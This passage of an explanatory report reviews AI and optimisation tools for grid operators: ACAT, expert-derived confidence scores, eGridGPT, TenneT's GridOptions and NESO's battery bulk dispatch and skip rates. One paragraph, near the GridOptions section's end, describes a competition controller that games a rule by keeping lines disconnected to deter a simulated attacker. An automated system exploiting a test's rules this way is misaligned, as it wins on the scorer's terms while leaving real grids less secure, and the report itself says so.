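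A test with one participant can reveal a defect. Bus numbers would slow down almost any operator, and they can be fixed without a larger sample. But one person's results cannot show how many operators would distrust ACAT, whether it slows people down in general, or whether a month's practice would change their minds. The participant was also new to both the test grid and the manual, so familiarity does not explain his preference for the manual. An operator on a familiar grid would know more and might find ACAT even less useful. The participant said he had not seen enough of ACAT to judge its reliability, the same reservation von Meier's operators had about a new switch. The researchers planned a larger study with several engineers.

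### Technology readiness and human readiness

Wenskovitch and colleagues use two scales to rate a tool's maturity. One, the technology readiness level, runs from 1 to 9 and measures whether the technology works, and in how realistic a setting. ACAT was at level 3, meaning that experiments and analysis had shown its core ability but nobody had yet demonstrated it in a realistic environment. It could handle only the loss of lines and transformers, on one grid with a fixed layout.

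Human readiness levels, a US national standard since 2021, measure how well people can use a technology in their work. A program could calculate a perfect remedy and still rate low because it printed the answer in bus numbers. The name is a little misleading, since a low level doesn't mean the people are at fault. In this case the fix was for the developers to print the substations' names.

The load-shedding advice is harder to classify. Disconnecting customers relieves an overloaded grid, so a developer might call the advice technically correct and attribute the operator's refusal to a lack of acceptance. An operator would call it wrong, because there were milder steps to try first, such as using an idle generator. Explaining the advice would not have helped much while that generator was available. The two papers come close to the operator's view. They suggest that making a tool more transparent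 may not be enough to build trust, and that its recommendations also have to improve.

The researchers argue for testing tools with users at this early stage, when changes are easy to make. They also suggest bringing the same participants back to test later versions, since they would already know the tool. But this participant's trust fell within a few runs and did not recover, even in scenarios where the researchers thought ACAT had helped. A grid company may therefore lose some of its operators' goodwill by showing them an unfinished tool, even if their advice is good.

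### An expert's estimate of when the model is wrong

The participant in the ACAT study could not tell when to believe the assistant. Many machine-learning models attach a confidence score to each answer, but the score can be wrong too, and users cannot see where it comes from. In another PNNL project, researchers studied whether an expert could supply a better score, which they call expert-derived confidence.

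Fallon, Yin and Anderson (2022), in *Method for Generating Expert Derived Confidence Scores*, worked with a classifier, a model that sorts data into categories. The classifier labeled one-minute recordings from the grid in the eastern United States as either a generator trip or another frequency disturbance, and was right about 85% of the time.

The expert was a power engineer who had trained transmission operators. He began with 62 events for which he could see whether the classifier had been right. He sorted them into groups on a digital whiteboard to find out what caused its errors, and settled on bumps in the middle of the curve, distortion and large spikes. He then looked at 62 unlabelled events and estimated how likely the classifier was to get each one right. This took him three hours. He gave one event with a spike a probability of 0.6 because the classifier had been right on three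 of the five similar events he had studied.

His estimates alone did not predict the classifier's mistakes (p = 0.29, where below 0.05 is the usual threshold for statistical significance), and the weak relationship ran in the wrong direction. The classifier's own score did predict them (p = 0.002), and the average of the two scores predicted them more strongly (p < 0.001). The project's leader, who had no expertise in power systems, did the same exercise, but adding his estimates did not improve the prediction.

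This might mean that knowledge of the grid adds something the classifier lacks. But there was only one expert and one novice, and all the events came from the data used to train the classifier. A smaller p-value also doesn't prove that one score predicts better than another. Fallon and colleagues did not yet know why estimates that failed on their own would help in combination.

The laboratory's publicity made stronger claims. PNNL's *Want Better AI?* (2023) reported that a few hours of human effort had vastly improved the system's assessment of its own decisions, and that in some analyses the accuracy of the confidence score had doubled. The release refers to results presented at a 2023 conference, which may include stronger analyses, but it gives the same 124 events and 85% figure. A later PNNL page (2024) calls the 85% a confidence score, although it is the proportion of answers that were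 correct.

The idea still suits control rooms better than these results suggest. An operator would get a warning in familiar terms, such as "this classifier is often fooled by spikes", from someone who knows both the grid and the model. During the 2003 blackout, operators similarly telephoned neighbouring control rooms for a second source of information.

### How eGridGPT is meant to work

NREL's project was a response to the amount of material operators have to know. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) point out in *eGridGPT* that NERC's standards alone fill 1,926 pages, and that regional rules and company manuals bring the total to several thousand. An operator may have only minutes to find the right page.

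The researchers interviewed people from the industry. The first report acknowledges five people, one each from CAISO, ERCOT and Microsoft and two from the computer company Dell. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, acknowledges ten people from grid companies, software suppliers and bodies that oversee reliability. Neither list gives job titles, and the first report does not record what the interviewees asked for. The design is therefore better evidence of what the industry wanted than of what operators on shift wanted.

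The planned workflow has eleven steps, which can be condensed to six:

1. The operator asks a question in ordinary language, while live measurements and the results of contingency analysis stream in.
2. The language model interprets the question in the light of these data and drafts possible actions, which the operator does not see yet.
3. A digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that follows the live measurements, tries out the drafts. Only the workable ones go forward.
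4. The operator assesses these and can add a complication, such as a failed communications link, for another round of simulation.
5. A further filter removes any action that could do serious harm, such as disconnecting a line that a large area depends on.
6. The operator reviews what remains and decides. eGridGPT cannot carry out an action itself.

The model would learn general power engineering first, then the industry's procedures and standards, and then the company's own documents. For the last stage, Choi and colleagues allow a company either to train the model further on its manuals and logs or to use retrieval, in which software searches the documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Retrieval seems the better choice for procedures, because the operator can read the original passage and a revised rule takes effect as soon as someone replaces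 the file.

eGridGPT simulates actions because language models sometimes invent plausible answers. The simulation can show that an action would work physically, but not that it is the right one to try first. ACAT's load shedding might well have passed such a test, since only the procedures make load shedding a last resort. eGridGPT would therefore depend on finding and applying the right procedure as much as on the simulation.

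A digital twin also depends on accurate data. The follow-up report describes a line that appears to carry 58 megawatts although the circuit breakers connecting it appear open. One of these readings must be wrong, and a simulation that uses the wrong reading may reject a good action or approve a bad one. Von Meier's operators made the same complaint about databases.

Choi and colleagues leave the final decision with the operator partly because eGridGPT cannot be held legally accountable. They also plan a log that records whether an action came from the operator or eGridGPT. By the last step, however, the operator sees only the options left after the software's filtering, and might not notice that a better one is missing.

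They also want to test eGridGPT on NERC's exam for operators. Passing would show broad knowledge, but human operators must also train extensively on their own grid and be certified by fellow operators. The follow-up report therefore proposes separate benchmarks for particular tasks, and possibly independent audits.

The only result in the first report comes from office work. Grid companies often use different names for the same equipment in their real-time models and their planning models, and staff can spend weeks matching them. A small language model matched them within minutes, and a simulation based on its matches closely followed one based on the real-time model. This could save engineers a lot of tedious work. The result gives little indication of how good eGridGPT's advice would be in an emergency, and the report describes no test with operators.

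### Matching the present to the past

eGridGPT's approach to decisions is based on recognition-primed decision making, the psychologist Gary Klein's account of how firefighters decide. In Klein's account, experts match a situation to ones they remember and test the first likely action instead of comparing a list of options. Anderson and colleagues compared this way of deciding with operators' thinking.

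In their follow-up report, Choi and colleagues describe an operator's decision in similar terms. The operator takes in the measurements, judges whether they are normal, and asks what would happen if the situation continued. The operator then looks for a procedure, simulates the options, agrees on a course with colleagues, gives the instruction, and checks the result. Kroposki shows a shorter sequence of alarm, similar case, simulation and instruction, with AI, a digital twin and an improved display alongside it.

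eGridGPT follows the order in which operators think, whereas ACAT presented a finished answer and its user had to work backwards to check whether it made sense. But eGridGPT's software would also find the match and come up with the first idea, both of which the expert does in Klein's theory. The operator would then choose from a list, which is the kind of comparison that experts usually skip.

This could help a new operator, who has few cases to remember. A veteran would have a second source of past cases but might get less practice at recalling them from memory. Rare emergencies are difficult for both, because there may be no similar case to find. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi lists extreme cases that the AI has never trained on among the obstacles to its use. The same problem affects learned controllers that would act in emergencies without an operator's approval.

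### Successors in 2025 and 2026

PNNL's recent work with operators has moved towards training. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes simulator sessions with four utilities. The researchers set out to measure situational awareness, but found that it did not fully capture how the operators thought, because the operators moved quickly from understanding a problem to planning a response. An assistant that only summarises the state of the grid would therefore leave out much of what operators need.

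Fallon's presentation includes a course on AI for non-technical staff but doesn't mention ACAT. The course has a version of the sorting exercise from the confidence project, in which trainees compare a model's correct and incorrect answers. In 2022 that exercise did not teach the expert to predict the classifier's errors, and Fallon and colleagues wanted to add repeated tests with feedback.

Other PNNL researchers are building AI agents, programs that call other software and carry out several steps by themselves. At an industry panel in 2026, Alex Anderson, who had worked on the ACAT trial, described agents that make the checks an operator would. They look for overloads and voltage violations, check what generators can still provide, and rerun contingency analysis on the action they recommend. This process is much closer to an operator's own reasoning than ACAT's was.

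The account of the panel comes from Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which sells software to the industry, and the article promotes OATI's product. According to Khuhro, CAISO now uses the software in production to review requests to take equipment out of service. Each night it analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, and staff make the final decision. The reviews previously took around 40 hours of analysts' time per day. Khuhro does not report how many problems the software misses. The software's main users are outage reviewers preparing for the next day, who have more time to check an answer than an operator with an overloaded line.

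NREL, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, has continued working on eGridGPT. Kroposki's slides from December 2025 describe an additional tool for sorting alarms. In the example shown, it suggests rerunning a power flow calculation or changing generators' output, and the operator answers yes or no. If the software then carried out the change, it would be acting after approval rather than only advising.

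Behr (2025), in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge*, reported that leading language models had done badly on EPRI's questions for grid professionals, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored best on the difficult open-ended ones. Language models have improved quickly, and newer ones have replaced all those tested, so the scores are a poor guide to what an assistant could do now.

In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) presented Stormbreaker, a test bed for language models and agents in power systems. DISTRIBUTECH's *Control Room of the Future* describes a workshop, sponsored by the National Laboratory of the Rockies, to prepare for a shared test bed centred on operators. None of these American accounts reports a trial of an assistant with operators on shift, whereas the European grid company TenneT has tested its advisory tool, GridOptions, with all the tool's users.

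## TenneT's GridOptions: an advisory tool tested with all its users

TenneT runs the transmission grid in the Netherlands. When a forecast shows that lines will overload, TenneT's GridOptions tool suggests ways to rearrange the grid's connections. It was one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a transmission control room. All eight operators who use it took part in its 2025 evaluation.

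### Too many ways to rearrange the grid

In one part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid, land is fairly cheap, so developers want to connect many solar parks there. The lines have little capacity to spare, and operators have to step in more often. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes similar problems across the country. In a growing number of regions, customers could not get a new or larger connection. TenneT regularly had to postpone maintenance, and the cost of having generators change their output had risen sharply.

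Changing the grid's layout, or topology, is a cheaper remedy. In a substation, lines connect to metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one bar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation electrically in two, so some of the power takes other routes. This can relieve an overloaded line, but doing it in the wrong substation can overload another line.

The first version of GridOptions covers nine substations and allows at most three open couplers at a time, which still leaves many possible combinations. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) counted between about 19,600 and 39,200 usable layouts for each hour of one busy day on part of TenneT's grid. An operator needs a layout for every hour, so there are roughly 1 followed by 106 zeros possible plans for the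 day. Without software, operators can only consider a few layouts they already know.

### From the forecast to the substation view

TenneT's operators check the next day's grid the evening before, so the developers could allow the software about an hour. It works in six steps:

1. It takes in a model of the grid and hourly forecasts of generation and demand.
2. It calculates the load on every line, for every allowed layout and every hour. It does this with all equipment in service and again after each possible single failure, which engineers call the N-1 test. To save time, it uses a simplified calculation that ignores voltage changes and losses.
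3. It discards most of the layouts and keeps those that stay within limits for many hours in a row. The developers named this step after the game Tetris.
4. It joins the remaining layouts into day plans, called strategies. Each move from one hour to the next has a cost that depends on line loading and switching. A shortest-path algorithm, the kind that route planners use, finds the cheapest way through the day. The software repeats this many times, giving different weight to loading and to switching each time.
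5. It groups similar strategies and picks a few from each group, which usually leaves 20 to 30.
6. It recalculates these with the more accurate simulation program that TenneT already uses in its daily work.

The operator sees a table that lists, for each strategy and hour, the heaviest line loading, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Values above a warning threshold appear in yellow or red. The default strategy keeps every coupler closed all day, and operators prefer it whenever it works. They can sort and filter the list, but it doesn't officially rank one strategy as the best.

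If a strategy looks promising, the operator opens a second table showing the load on each line after each failure. A drawing of the substation, in the same style as the control system, then shows which switches to change. GridOptions cannot operate the switches.

GridOptions uses mathematical optimisation, and none of these steps involves a model that learns from data. Its developers mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed up the tool. Operators' acceptance of GridOptions is therefore weak evidence of how they would receive a neural network.

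The version that TenneT first put into service was also simpler than the six-step process. The full search took too long, and new strategies every day would have overloaded the operators, who must understand a strategy thoroughly before applying it. The developers therefore ran the search separately for each of many past days and drew up a fixed shortlist of strategies. They planned to update it about once a month, after going through new strategies with the operators. For each new day, the tool only calculates how the shortlisted strategies would perform.

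This suits operators who want to see equipment work for a while before they rely on it, as von Meier found they did in the 1990s. An operator who sees the same strategies every evening can learn how they behave. But a shortlist based on past days may not contain the best strategy for an unusual day, when an operator may need help most.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies can often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%. They also report a significant improvement over the strategies operators often consider, but give no figures for this.

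### Evidence about several options instead of one answer

The developers describe GridOptions as a form of "evaluative AI". The term comes from Miller's (2023) position paper *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, which introduces it with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends the answer, as most decision-support tools do. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

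Miller argues that people handle single recommendations badly. Some accept wrong ones because they trust the machine too much, and others reject right ones because they trust it too little. Explanations often don't help, because many people pay little attention to them. In one experiment, people who had to decide before seeing the recommendation were slightly less likely to follow bad advice, but they liked this arrangement least.

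An evaluative tool therefore gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the judgement to the person. Miller intends this for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore and for which a person is accountable. Planning tomorrow's grid in the evening fits most of this description, though operators do it every day. Responding to a line that overloads without warning doesn't fit, because it leaves little time to explore.

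An invented example shows how this works in GridOptions. Suppose the software finds these three strategies for tomorrow:

| Invented strategy | Heaviest line loading after any single failure | Switchings during the day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: leave every coupler closed | 118% | 0 |
| B: open one coupler in the morning and close it in the evening | 104% | 2 |
| C: rearrange several substations during the day | 90% | 9 |

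None of the three options is better than another on both loading and number of switchings. The best one depends on how many percentage points of extra loading the operator would accept to avoid one switching. If each switching counts as 1 point, the totals are 118 for A, 106 for B and 99 for C, so C is best because it has the lowest total. At 3 points, the totals are 118, 110 and 117, and B is best. At 10 points, A is best, because B rises to 124 and C to 180. The software tries many weightings, so it finds all three options without needing the operator's preference in advance.

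A tool that works like Bluster would pick a weighting and recommend, say, C. The table shows the operator that C removes the overload but needs nine switchings, each of which wears the equipment and could go wrong. The operator may also know that a crew will be working in one of C's substations, or may expect more cloud than forecast. B might then be enough, with a generator on standby for the worst hour.

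GridOptions is only partly like Prudence, because it generates all the options itself. Operators cannot yet enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's options. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, lists this feature as a future improvement.

The evidence for evaluative AI in general is encouraging. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who were shown evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions than people who received recommendations, and relied on the software less. They were also slightly more likely to ignore it when it could have helped. These experiments did not involve grid operators. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, adds that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may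 prefer a simple recommendation, which could be a problem at the end of a long shift.

### What the eight operators did in the 2025 evaluation

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions in the control room with its eight users, all senior operators, one at a time. Each filled in a questionnaire about trust in AI support and then attempted 11 small tasks, such as finding the right table. The researchers recorded whether the operator completed each task alone, with help or not at all.

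Three of the eight operators came back for a second session. The researchers chose two who had done very well in the first, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the results, and one who had done less well. The three worked more freely on a few larger tasks while the researchers recorded them, then rated the tool's usability and their own workload.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
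| --- | --- | --- |
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Similarity between operators' ways of working | 99.3 | 3 |

No operator failed a task. Four needed no help, two asked only about the substation drawings at the end, and the other two asked for help more often. In the second session, the operators worked in the order the designers had expected. They chose a forecast, found the overloaded hours and lines, added alternative strategies to the table and compared them. Sometimes they skipped the substation drawing because they already knew which switches the strategy needed. The fixed shortlist may explain this.

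The task score shows that operators could find their way around the tool, but not whether they chose a good strategy. Without a comparison group, the test also cannot show whether they chose a better strategy than they would have without GridOptions. The workload score is limited evidence too. An average of exactly 0 presumably means that all three operators gave the lowest possible ratings, so the tasks were easy for people who knew the tool. Viebahn and colleagues want to use the results as a baseline for later versions, but the workload score cannot show any improvement because 0 is already the minimum.

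Trust received the lowest of the favourable scores. The operators had little experience of AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, though they thought AI could help in their work. They disagreed about how much they needed to know about an AI's reasoning. In the usability ratings, the tool scored lowest on how well its functions fitted together.

The researchers acknowledge several gaps. The operators never received poor advice, so the test could not show whether they would have noticed it or accepted it out of automation bias. The test also didn't put operators in a stressful situation or follow them over months of use. It is still unclear whether using GridOptions builds trust, and the single participant in the ACAT trial lost trust within a few runs.

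All eight users took part in the first session, so the results for trust and task success cannot be due to a lucky choice of volunteers. But the results cover only eight senior people at one company, and the developers had involved operators in designing the tool. The lead author, Jan Viebahn, works for TenneT and also led the paper that introduced GridOptions. Two of the other four authors are at Linköping University in Sweden, so the study had some outside involvement but was not an independent evaluation.

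### Two half-shifts in the control room

*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) gives a better idea of the setting in which operators use GridOptions. For this master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, with Viebahn as company mentor, Koster spent the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next in TenneT's control room for the 150- and 110-kilovolt grid. Koster watched eight operators and talked with four of them, two senior and two regular. The visit was very short, but several overloads occurred during it.

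Each operator had six screens and shared a large display wall with the others. GridOptions was one of many tools, alongside the control system, forecasts of load, weather and power prices, maintenance schedules and the telephone. Operators compared its suggestions with their own judgement, much as its designers intended. They also checked most information against a second source. Koster attributes this to operators having to answer for their decisions. Better advice from the tool would not remove that reason for checking.

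The forecasts were a bigger problem. They came only every one to three hours, often did not match what was happening on the grid, and did not show why an overload would occur.

In the incident that Koster followed most closely, the load on one connection rose to 110%. The senior operator began to prepare a backup plan and opened the forecast, which showed no overload there. When the load reached 120%, the alarms confirmed that the operator had to act. The operator thought of two ways to reroute the power and tested both in the control system's simulation, but neither was enough. Paying generators to change their output would have taken too long.

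The operator then isolated a section of the grid. This removed the overload, but the grid could no longer withstand the loss of any single element. The operator next arranged for two producers to reduce their output to remove a surplus of 50 megawatts. The operator found only afterwards that the cause was a plant generating 70 megawatts after declaring it would produce nothing.

Despite its usability score of 91.7, GridOptions could hardly have helped in the most stressful part of the shift, because it starts from a forecast and this one contained no overload. The operator also needed an answer within minutes. Better forecasts, or software that detected the undeclared 70 megawatts, might have helped this operator more than a better list of strategies.

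Koster also criticises the tools for showing results without letting operators use them to try something else. Operators already form theories about what is going on and test them in the control system, but GridOptions gives them no way to do the same for tomorrow's plan.

### Whether the list is complete

An operator who looks at 20 or 30 strategies may wonder whether the software has missed a better one. Sorting the table won't reveal it, because sorting only reorders the strategies already listed.

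Groeneveld and colleagues show that the worry is reasonable. They used real data from one very congested day, when the usual layout would have failed the N-1 test in almost every hour. They compared plans on four measures: the heaviest loading, the largest number of extra couplers open at once, the number of times the layout changes, and the hours spent away from the usual layout. A plan stays on the list if no other plan is at least as good on all four and better on at least one.

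Their exact method relies on operators wanting few changes. A day with at most five changes has at most six blocks of hours, each with a single layout, and there are only 44,552 ways to divide the day into such blocks. The method first calculates the lowest possible loading for each block. Because the worst hour of the day is the worst hour of its worst block, the method can then find the best plan for every division without trying all the layouts hour by hour. This took under three minutes, excluding the substantial work of calculating line loadings for all the layouts.

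For comparison, they ran an evolutionary search, which starts with a collection of plans, combines and randomly alters them, and keeps the best. They gave it 30 minutes and tried it with different settings and random starting points.

The exact method found 83 different trade-offs. The best version of the evolutionary search found nine of them, and none of its plans removed the overload. Yet some plans that did remove it needed no more than two extra open couplers at a time, and some changed the layout only once. An operator who saw only the evolutionary search's results could have concluded that switching would not solve the problem, and paid generators to change their output.

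This does not prove that GridOptions misses such plans, because it uses a different kind of search and Groeneveld and colleagues did not compare it with their method. But GridOptions is not guaranteed to find them all either, and the invented example shows how it could miss one. Suppose a fourth strategy, D, has five switchings and a heaviest loading of 99%. Many operators would choose it because it removes the overload with four fewer switchings than C. But D does not come first under any weighting, because it beats B only if a switching counts as less than about 1.7 percentage points and beats C only if a switching counts as more than 2.25. GridOptions reduces this risk by keeping several of the best strategies for each weighting. If a switching counts as 2 points, for example, D comes third, just behind B and C.

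An exact method would give the operator a firmer answer by guaranteeing that no other plan in the model is better on all four measures. But the guarantee covers only the model, and Groeneveld and colleagues used the simplified load calculation, treated the forecast as certain and studied only one day. Their method also cannot account for how many individual couplers have to change between one layout and the next. GridOptions does consider this number, which matters to TenneT.

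A complete list would also be too long to read. Nearly 164 million plans share the 83 trade-offs, so someone still has to decide which plans to show. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest a feature the tool lacks, which would let operators enter a plan of their own and see how it compares. This would probably be the most useful feature for an operator who already has a plan in mind. If that plan was better than everything on the list, the operator would have proof that the list had a gap, and the developers would have an example to learn from.

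### From assistance to joint decisions

GridOptions is a case study in AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. The project's participants include TenneT, RTE (the French transmission company), SBB (the Swiss railway company), universities and research institutes. Its framework, by Leyli-abadi and colleagues, describes three ways for people and AI to work together. In the first, the AI assists and the operator keeps full control, as with GridOptions. In the third, the AI carries out tasks by itself and people step in if something fails.

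The second, joint decision-making, is the least familiar. The operator and the AI can both observe the grid, make decisions and act, and each must keep the other informed of what it is doing. The AI also learns from the operator's responses. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want TenneT to move beyond assistance only after GridOptions has proved reliable, robust and easy to explain. They note that the tool still doesn't measure how uncertain its results are.

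They also propose "hypervision", a single interface that combines information from the separate tools and organises it around the tasks that need doing, so that operators don't have to piece it together from alarms and screens. This would address the fragmentation that Koster saw, but it would also make operators depend on one system to select what matters, so Koster insists that the underlying data should remain accessible.

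Koster designed a mock-up to show what joint planning with GridOptions might look like. In one scenario, the operator notices that most of the good strategies include the same substation change, locks it in, and asks the software to find a second change to go with it. Some overloads remain in two areas, so the operator asks for another search there and then adopts a plan in stages. The software keeps testing the plan against new forecasts and warns the operator when the plan no longer works. The operator can also move back and forth along a timeline to see how the forecast and the plan have changed, which one reviewer compared to watching a rain radar.

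TenneT's control-room researcher and the tool's lead engineer reviewed the mock-up, and both considered it feasible. But the engineer questioned how much control it gave the operator, and thought an optimisation tool should ideally do the job by itself once it has the right limits. Koster wanted operators to stay involved, partly so that they would keep their skills. No operators reviewed the mock-up, because staff shortages made this hard to arrange.

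A 2026 competition linked to the project tested software that controls a simulated grid without an operator. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the five top-ranked entries. At each step, the software selects promising actions, such as a new substation layout or a change in generation, simulates the next ten minutes for each and chooses the best. It kept the grid running to the end in 189 of 208 scenarios. It runs fast enough for real-time use and does not rely on a learned decision rule.

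The controller also exploited a rule of the competition. A simulated attacker disconnected lines without warning, but it could not start an attack in a region where one of its target lines was already out of service. The controller therefore kept one such line disconnected in each region whenever the grid could cope without it. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends on this rule. On a real grid, a storm can bring down a second line whether or not the first is in service, so an operator using this tactic would lose spare capacity without gaining any protection.

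## Great Britain's battery dispatch: measuring when engineers depart from the cheapest choice

TenneT's operators use GridOptions to plan the next day, but the operators who balance supply and demand in Great Britain often have only minutes to decide. They work for the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which in 2024 took over from the Electricity System Operator (ESO), then part of National Grid. NESO calls its control room operators engineers. Since December 2024, outsiders have been able to check afterwards whether the engineers had a cheaper choice available.

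Owners of power stations and batteries sell most of their output in advance, in half-hour periods. NESO closes the remaining gap between supply and demand through a market called the Balancing Mechanism. For each unit, the owner sets a price for producing more (an offer) and a price for producing less (a bid). A battery can also charge when NESO accepts its bid. An operator who needs more power should normally take the cheapest offers first, which the industry calls merit order.

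### Six batteries or one power station

This worked well when the market consisted of a few large power stations. Waqquas Bukhsh, a lecturer at the University of Strathclyde, explains in Utility Week's *Opening up balancing to batteries* that an operator typically needed about 40 seconds to instruct one unit. Getting 300 megawatts therefore took 40 seconds from one power station but four minutes from six 50-megawatt batteries. Great Britain had 7.5 gigawatts of large batteries by the end of 2025, equivalent to 150 batteries of that size, and the government wants at least three times as much by 2030.

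Operators also had more work because the control room's systems had no data on how much energy was left in a battery. ESO's *Enhancing Energy Storage in the Balancing Mechanism*, a set of answers to battery owners, describes a workaround called the 15-minute rule, under which operators assumed that a battery could sustain its declared power for 15 minutes and gave it no instruction longer than that. To run six batteries for an hour, an operator would have needed to issue 24 instructions, which would have taken 16 minutes.

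ESO soon eased both problems. By March 2024 it had extended the rule to 30 minutes and cut the time for a single manual instruction from about 45 seconds to under 10, according to ESO's *Balancing Programme Webinar* (2024). An engineer could then instruct six batteries manually in about a minute. But the number of instructions kept growing. In June 2026, NESO took more than 200,000 balancing actions, an average of one every 13 seconds.

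### Bulk dispatch and its first month

Bukhsh wrote the algorithm that was meant to take over most of this work, the bulk dispatch optimiser. It works in four steps:

1. The operator enters a requirement, such as 100 megawatts in 15 minutes.
2. The optimiser reads the units' prices and technical limits, such as how fast each can change its output and how long it must then keep running.
3. It looks for the cheapest set of units that meets the requirement and prepares an instruction for each. ESO designed it to do this within about a minute.
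4. The operator checks the list and sends every instruction with one press of a button, or removes some units and runs the optimiser again.

The dispatch software uses mathematical optimisation, not a learned model, and the operator approves each batch. Swissgrid's software, by contrast, now activates balancing energy by itself. At first the British optimiser covered two groups of units (the control room calls them "zones"), one for batteries and one for other small units. It runs on the Open Balancing Platform, which should replace the control room's older dispatch systems by 2027.

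ESO told battery owners the platform would increase dispatch capability by 550%, and launched it on 12 December 2023. Three days later it stopped using bulk dispatch for batteries, after the optimiser had accepted small amounts of very expensive power, at up to £99,000 per megawatt-hour according to Modo Energy, a market analysis firm. Paul Mason of the battery developer Harmony Energy thought some owners had set extreme prices because they did not want ESO to call on them. ESO traced the fault to a rare case in which the optimiser changed a unit's output quickly near the boundary between two half-hour periods.

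Bulk dispatch for batteries returned with a fix on 8 January 2024. ESO corrected a second cause of high prices in February and a third in March, which testers had found before it affected the control room. The amounts of energy were small, so the fault added little to customers' bills. But the approval step had not stopped the expensive instructions. Bukhsh describes the operator's part as a "sense check", and an operator can easily miss one absurd price in a long list that must be sent within minutes.

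Modo Energy found that over the next eight weeks, ESO used 47% more battery energy per week than in the eight weeks before, and sent about half of it through the new platform. 86% of individual batteries gained and 14% lost. According to NESO's web page *Skip rates*, the volume of battery energy that the control room called on rose by 425% between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025. The number of instructions rose by 1,347%, so the average instruction shrank to a little over a third of its former size. This fits a complaint by Ben Guest, who manages a battery fund at Gresham House, that batteries were getting "loads and loads of trades but they're absolutely tiny".

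### How NESO counts a skip

Before the launch, battery owners had complained for years that the control room passed over their batteries in favour of gas power stations. ESO did not calculate how often this happened. In 2024 it developed a method with the consultancy LCP Delta, and NESO now publishes the results daily.

A skip is the choice of a dearer unit when a cheaper one could have done the job. The calculation covers five minutes at a time and treats bids and offers separately. It ranks the available units by price and marks the cheapest ones that would have met the need as "in merit". Any energy that was in merit but that NESO didn't use counts as skipped:

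skip rate = skipped energy ÷ in-merit energy

NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026), a presentation to the industry, gives an example with eleven units of 1 megawatt-hour each, numbered from cheapest to most expensive. The operator needs 5 megawatt-hours, so units 1 to 5 are in merit, but it takes units 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9. It skips units 3 and 4, so the skip rate is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%.

The result depends heavily on which units the calculation leaves out. Suppose unit 3 had to keep its power free to correct the frequency, and the operator took unit 9 only to get it ready for the same duty. Without these two units, the need is 4 megawatt-hours and units 1, 2, 4 and 5 are in merit. Only unit 4 counts as skipped, so the rate is 25%.

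NESO's main measure also excludes wind farms' offers, units that need more than half an hour's notice, and actions that operators take because of network limits. By NESO's figures, the measure covers less than a quarter of the energy NESO calls on in the Balancing Mechanism. It includes units with frequency duties, though NESO publishes a second version that excludes them.

The skip rate also depends on the total against which skips are measured. NESO's *Skip Rate Forum* (2025) shows that the same skips can make up 50% of the actions taken to balance energy but only 10% of all actions. In January 2025, the batteries NESO skipped accounted for 45% of battery offers in merit but 8% of all offers in merit. Rates for a single technology usually use that technology's offers in merit as the total, as do the rates below.

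The skip rate compares NESO's choices with a price ranking that it draws up afterwards, so it doesn't measure how often operators override the optimiser. An operator can approve the optimiser's list unchanged and still create skips. For example, a power station may be cheap for only one half-hour. To have it at full output for that whole half-hour, NESO has to raise its output beforehand and lower it afterwards, at a worse price. This can be the cheapest plan overall, but other units count as skipped in the minutes on either side. Network limits and missing data can also force a skip. Conversely, an operator who removes a unit from the list creates a skip only if the replacement is more expensive.

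In January 2026, when the overall rate was 32%, NESO estimated that the rate could not fall below 21%, which would make about two-thirds of it unavoidable. This estimate deserves some caution because it rests on a simplified analysis with limited data, and because a high minimum makes NESO's performance look better.

### Fewer skips until the summer of 2026

The overall skip rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% in December. The battery rate averaged 49% in the first half of 2025 and 38% in the first half of 2026, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform*. The rate for pumped storage, which stores energy by pumping water uphill, fell from 59% to 49%.

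In *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy*, Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues (2026) attribute the improvement to better control-room tools that make it easier to dispatch in merit order and to see skips. But their data show that the battery skip rate stayed roughly level during the first months of 2026, so most of the improvement came earlier.

Then the overall rate rose again, from 30% in May to 35% in June and 39% in July. In NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026), the battery rate for July is about 44%, the same as a year earlier, while the rate for large gas power stations fell from 38% to 26% over that year. The gap between batteries and gas therefore widened, although NESO had aimed for rough parity between technologies by March 2026. NESO's *Skip Rate Reduction Target* (2026) records that many companies in the industry wanted parity too. NESO also narrowly missed its overall target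 of 30% for the first half of 2026, averaging 31%.

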